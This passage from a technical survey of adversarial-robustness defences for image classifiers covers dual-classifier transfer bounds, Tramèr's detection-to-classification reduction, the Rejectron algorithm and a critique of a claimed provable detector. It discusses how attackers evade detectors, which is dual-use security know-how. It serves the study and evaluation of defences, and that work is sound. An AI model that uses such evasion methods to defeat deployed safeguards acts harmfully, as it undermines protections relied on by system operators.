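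Suppose that ε is 1, every attack fools F, R is 10%, p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. If the gradients are parallel everywhere, at least 77.5% of attacks transfer. The bound falls to 60% if the smallest cosine between the gradients is 0.99, and to 22% if it is 0.9. If the smallest cosine is below about 0.81, the bound is negative and so gives no information.

Because the bound subtracts R, it guarantees more transfer as F and G become more accurate. A companion needs high accuracy to agree with F on natural images, so it can only avoid the guarantee by having different gradients or by being harder to fool. However, S is a minimum over every image and label, so a single image with perpendicular gradients makes the bound vacuous, and two separately trained networks probably have many such images. The bound therefore does not prove that accurate classifiers must share adversarial examples.

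### Why different gradients are not enough

*TRS* also proves an upper bound, which guarantees low transfer if the two models have perpendicular gradients and are both smooth. A simple calculation shows why it needs both conditions. Suppose that F and G each output the target label once their loss on it has fallen by a, that both gradients have length s at the natural image, and that the cosine between them is c. A change of length ε can fool both only if

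ε · s · √((1 + c)/2) + βε²/2 ≥ a

The first term is the most that a change to the input can lower the average of the two losses if both gradients stay constant. The second is the most that curvature can add to that reduction. With β = 0 the models are linear, and perpendicular gradients lengthen the shortest joint attack by 41%, as before. With a = 1, s = 1, c = 0 and ε = 1.2, the first term is 0.85, so linear models would be safe. But the guarantee disappears once β reaches 0.21, even though each gradient can then change by only about a quarter of its length over the whole step.

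*TRS* illustrates the extreme case with two boundaries that are arbitrarily close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Two saw-toothed lines along the same path can be like this if one rises at 45 degrees wherever the other falls at 45 degrees. Any step longer than the height of the teeth can cross both. Smooth models cannot have such boundaries because their gradients cannot turn sharply at each tooth.

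To meet these conditions, a companion would have to be accurate, smooth, and perpendicular to F around every image, not just at the training images, where a designer can measure the angle. The guarantee would also hold against an adaptive attacker, because the calculation covers every change within the budget. Even then, the companion would increase the distance an attacker has to cover by only 41%.

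### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Comparing F and G differently, or using a detector without a companion, might gain more. Tramèr (2022) proved a limit on all of these approaches in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Any system that detects attacks up to distance ε can be turned into a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that gives correct labels up to distance ε/2.

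The theorem treats the whole defence as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on a natural image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr builds a classifier from it that handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output the label of x′.
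3. If no such image exists, output a random label.

The new classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every natural image where the system is robust at ε. Consider an attacker who moves such an image x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches for an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂. The search always succeeds because x is one such image. It may find a different image x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂ and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x. This means x′ is at most ε from x, so the system labels it correctly too.

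For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, with a natural cat at 0. The system answers "cat" up to 0.3, rejects everything from there to 0.85, and answers "dog" beyond that. It is robust at distance 0.8. If an attacker moves the cat to 0.4, the system rejects it. The classifier then searches within 0.4 of that point, from 0 to 0.8. The system labels every input it accepts in that range "cat", so the classifier returns "cat". If the attacker could move the cat to 0.5, the search would extend to 0.9 and might return "dog".

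Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the valid message closest to the one received.

The converse also holds: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input if the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. If an attack at distance ε got past this detector with a wrong label, the classifier would give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the attack, including the midpoint between the attack and the natural image. The classifier would then be wrong at distance ε/2 from the natural image, which contradicts its robustness. Such a midpoint always exists under L2 and L∞ distance, but may not exist when distance is the number of changed pixels. The detector also rejects some natural images,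 so its natural accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Using the theorem to check a claim

Researchers have studied robust classification for longer and tested it harder than detection, so the theorem lets them judge a detector by the classifier it implies. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector's results amounted to 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

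The same check works for some of the defences in the previous sections. Robust accuracy with rejection is at least 100% minus three shares: natural images that F mislabels, natural images that the detector rejects, and attacks that succeed. The table assumes 7% for the first and 5% for the second:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Reported attack success | Budget | Implied classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SID, original evaluation | at most 9% | 2.5/255 | 79% at 1.3/255 |
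| RADAR | 2% | 16/255 | 86% at 8/255 |
| Companion trained on joint attacks | 57% | 8/255 | 31% at 4/255 |

The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255. RADAR's figures imply a higher accuracy at twice that distance, which is another reason to suspect that its test attack was weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results for the jointly trained companion are plausible. SID's claim also passes the check because it covers only small perturbations, but Bryniarski and colleagues' attack succeeded against SID more than 90% of the time at that perturbation size. The check can therefore expose implausible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false. It also requires error rates at a fixed threshold, so it cannot be applied to a detector's AUC alone.

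### What a slow classifier leaves open

The argument's weak point is the search in step 2. If the values of a CIFAR-10 image are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each may change by up to 4, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to search. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier is robust at half the distance.

Tramèr doubts that letting a classifier run slowly makes it much more robust in practice. On one artificial task, robust classifiers need more training data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so its failures on new images seem to come from too little data. The construction leaves the detector's training unchanged, so it needs no extra data. If the robustness claimed for a detector is real, someone has found a way to get far more robustness from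 the same images.

For a defence like SID, the search may also be easier than in the worst case, because F, G and D are differentiable and gradient descent on D's score is a natural way to look for an accepted image. If the defence is robust, an imperfect search may fail to find an accepted image, but any it does find will have the correct label.

Certified defences, which come with a proof for each image, offer some evidence that the factor of two is realistic. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

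### Rejectron: choosing the companion after the attack

A defender can get a stronger guarantee by choosing the companion classifiers only after the attacker has submitted a whole batch of inputs. Rejectron, an algorithm from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), does this and places no limit on how far the attacker may alter the inputs.

Rejectron works with two labels and a fixed class of possible classifiers. The defender first trains F on n labelled natural examples. The attacker, who knows F and the algorithm, takes a batch of n natural test examples and replaces as many as desired with anything at all. Rejectron then does the following:

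1. For each classifier G in the class, compute a score: the share of the batch that is still accepted and on which F and G differ, minus (n + 1) times the share of training examples on which they differ.
2. Take the G with the highest score. If the score is above a threshold e, reject every input on which F and G differ, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop, and use F's labels for all inputs that remain.

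Each disagreement with F on a training example lowers a companion's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than the companion could gain from the whole batch, so every companion that Rejectron uses agrees with F on all the training examples. Rejectron has the same aim as SID's min-max problem, but applies it to the inputs the attacker has actually sent.

Suppose inputs are points on a line, and each classifier in the class labels one interval "dog" and everything else "cat". The ten training examples, at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, are all cats, so F labels everything "cat". In truth, inputs between 6.2 and 6.8 are dogs. The batch contains six natural cats, at 1.4, 2.7, 3.5, 5.1, 7.6 and 8.3, and four dogs the attacker placed at 6.4, 6.5, 6.5 and 6.6. The threshold is 0.15.

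A companion that labels 6.1 to 6.9 "dog" differs from F on four of the ten test inputs and on no training examples, so it scores 0.4. Extending its interval down to 5.05 would add the cat at 5.1 but also the training example at 6, lowering the score to 0.5 − 11 × 0.1 = −0.6. Rejectron therefore rejects everything from 6.1 to 6.9. In the next round, each remaining gap between training examples contains at most one test input, so no companion scores more than 0.1 and the algorithm stops. It has rejected all four attacks and no natural inputs.

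### The guarantee and its proof

If the correct labelling belongs to the class, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the following holds for every batch the attacker could submit. At most a share e of the batch is accepted with a wrong label, and Rejectron rejects at most a share e of the natural test examples, where

e = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/ρ)

and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For single intervals d is 2, since no interval can include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

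The first part holds because the correct labelling agrees with F on every training example, so it is always available as a companion. If accepted inputs that F mislabelled made up more than a share e of the whole batch, this companion would score above e and Rejectron could not have stopped.

Rejectron is unlikely to falsely reject many natural test examples. Every companion agrees with F on the training examples, so Rejectron never rejects those. Each round rejects more than a share e of the batch, so there are at most 1/e rounds, and the final rejection rule combines only a few simple classifiers. Such a rule is unlikely to accept all n training examples and still reject many natural test examples, which come from the same distribution.

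### The price

For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and ρ = 5%, e is 7.6%, so an attacker could still get about 760 wrong labels accepted. That may be good enough for a service that screens large numbers of spam images, but not for a login system that one successful attack can defeat. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do much better than √(d/n), so halving e takes roughly four times as many training and test examples.

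The class must also be simple. With the same number of examples, e exceeds 100% once the VC dimension d passes about 350. A network that can memorise any labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the formula guarantees nothing for deep networks at realistic sample sizes. Limiting d excludes companions that copy F everywhere except at a few memorised points, which SID's min-max problem does not exclude.

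Finding the best companion also takes a lot of computation. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce it to ordinary training on an artificial data set, which contains every training example n + 1 times with F's label and every accepted test example once with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this set has the highest score. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the set has about 100 million entries, and the solver may have to run up to 13 times. It must also find the classifier with the fewest errors when none fits all the labels, which is often much harder than finding a classifier when one does fit them all. Gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to do this, and if the solver misses the best companion, Rejectron could stop too early.

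The guarantee weakens further if even the best classifier in the class makes errors. If its error rate is 2%, no algorithm is guaranteed to keep both wrong labels and false rejections below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a variant that does not use F and instead finds two classifiers that agree with each other on the training examples and differ on the batch. It works with any number of labels but needs a more powerful solver. They tested a much simplified version on handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and added 3,000 near-copies of each image to the batch. A model trained to tell the batch from the training data could reject most of the copies but few natural letters. SelectiveNet, an earlier classifier that can abstain but does not use the batch, had an error rate of 76.78%.

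### Why the guarantee does not cover a fixed companion

SID and the other designs choose G before the attack. In the interval example, the defender would have to place G's "dog" interval without seeing the batch. An interval in any of the nine gaps between training examples would fit the data equally well, but one in the wrong gap would detect nothing. Rejecting inputs in all nine gaps would stop every attack but also reject every new natural input between 1 and 10.

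The proof fails at the same point, because it requires the correct labelling to be available as a companion after the attacker has moved. With G already in place, an attacker needs only one input that F and G mislabel in the same way, and can submit it repeatedly. Knowing Rejectron's code does not help in this way. The attacker can work out which inputs it will reject, but the rejections change with the batch. Working in batches could help a defender who screens uploads once a day, but not a car that has to react to each image as it arrives.

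### A claim of provable detection

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) claims a guarantee for a detector that checks each image as it arrives. Like a dual-classifier defence, the detector compares two views of the input, although the second does not come from a classifier. The first is the list of features that F computes. The second is the image after a keyed rounding step, which scales each colour value to a whole number and moves it to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each value determines whether it moves down or up. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41.

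The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images in each view and measures how differently the two sets are arranged. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the points of two sets so that the distances within each set match as well as possible. A small classifier turns six such measurements into a verdict. The main theorem puts a margin between the discrepancies of natural and attacked images. Kaul and colleagues describe the resulting inconsistencies as unavoidable, but their proofs assume a good deal about the attacker:

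- The attacker changes each colour value by at most ε.
- The attacker does not know the secret bits and chooses the perturbation independently of them.
- The average squared shift in F's features is at most dσ²ε², where d is the number of colour values and σ a constant. The proofs put the same kind of cap on the shift of the rounded image.
- The attack leaves the image's set of nearest neighbours unchanged.

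The last assumption excludes the attacks that matter most. Kaul and colleagues themselves describe an attacked image as jumping from its own class towards a wrong one in F's features, which would normally give it new neighbours. The cap on the shift is also doubtful for the rounded image, because rounding can turn a tiny change into a much larger one. For example, increasing a value from 0.409 to 0.410 can change its rounded version from 0.37 to 0.41.

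The assumptions also do not guarantee a positive margin. The theorem defines the margin as zero whenever the bounds for natural and attacked images overlap. Kaul and colleagues state that the margin grows with ε², but this would require a minimum shift in the features, and they assume only a maximum. Their explicit bound on the gap between near and far neighbours in F's features shrinks as ε grows.

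Kaul and colleagues' own example shows how demanding the conditions are. They measured a gap of 3.567. For a successful attack, the gap has to exceed 2 plus twice the distance from the image to the farthest reference image in the rounded view, so that distance would have to be below 0.78. For CIFAR-10, this means that every reference photograph differs from the image by less than about 4/255 per colour value. Real photographs differ far more, so the certified margin is zero. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are local and depend on the cap and on regular neighbourhoods.

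In tests, accuracy was above 95% on 12 of 13 types of oblivious attack, and 84–90% against an attacker who knew everything except the secret bits. But the latter attack used a fixed weight and penalised any change in F's features. Because F computes its label from those features, the penalty directly hindered the attempt to fool F. An attack on the six measurements would be a better test.

Tramèr's check is another reason for caution. The figures reported for AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imply about 88% robust accuracy with rejection, assuming equal numbers of natural and attacked images. If that held for every attack, it would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best one in Tramèr's comparison. The two are not strictly comparable, because the implied classifier would depend on keeping the bits secret, while the other was tested against an attacker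 who knew everything about it.
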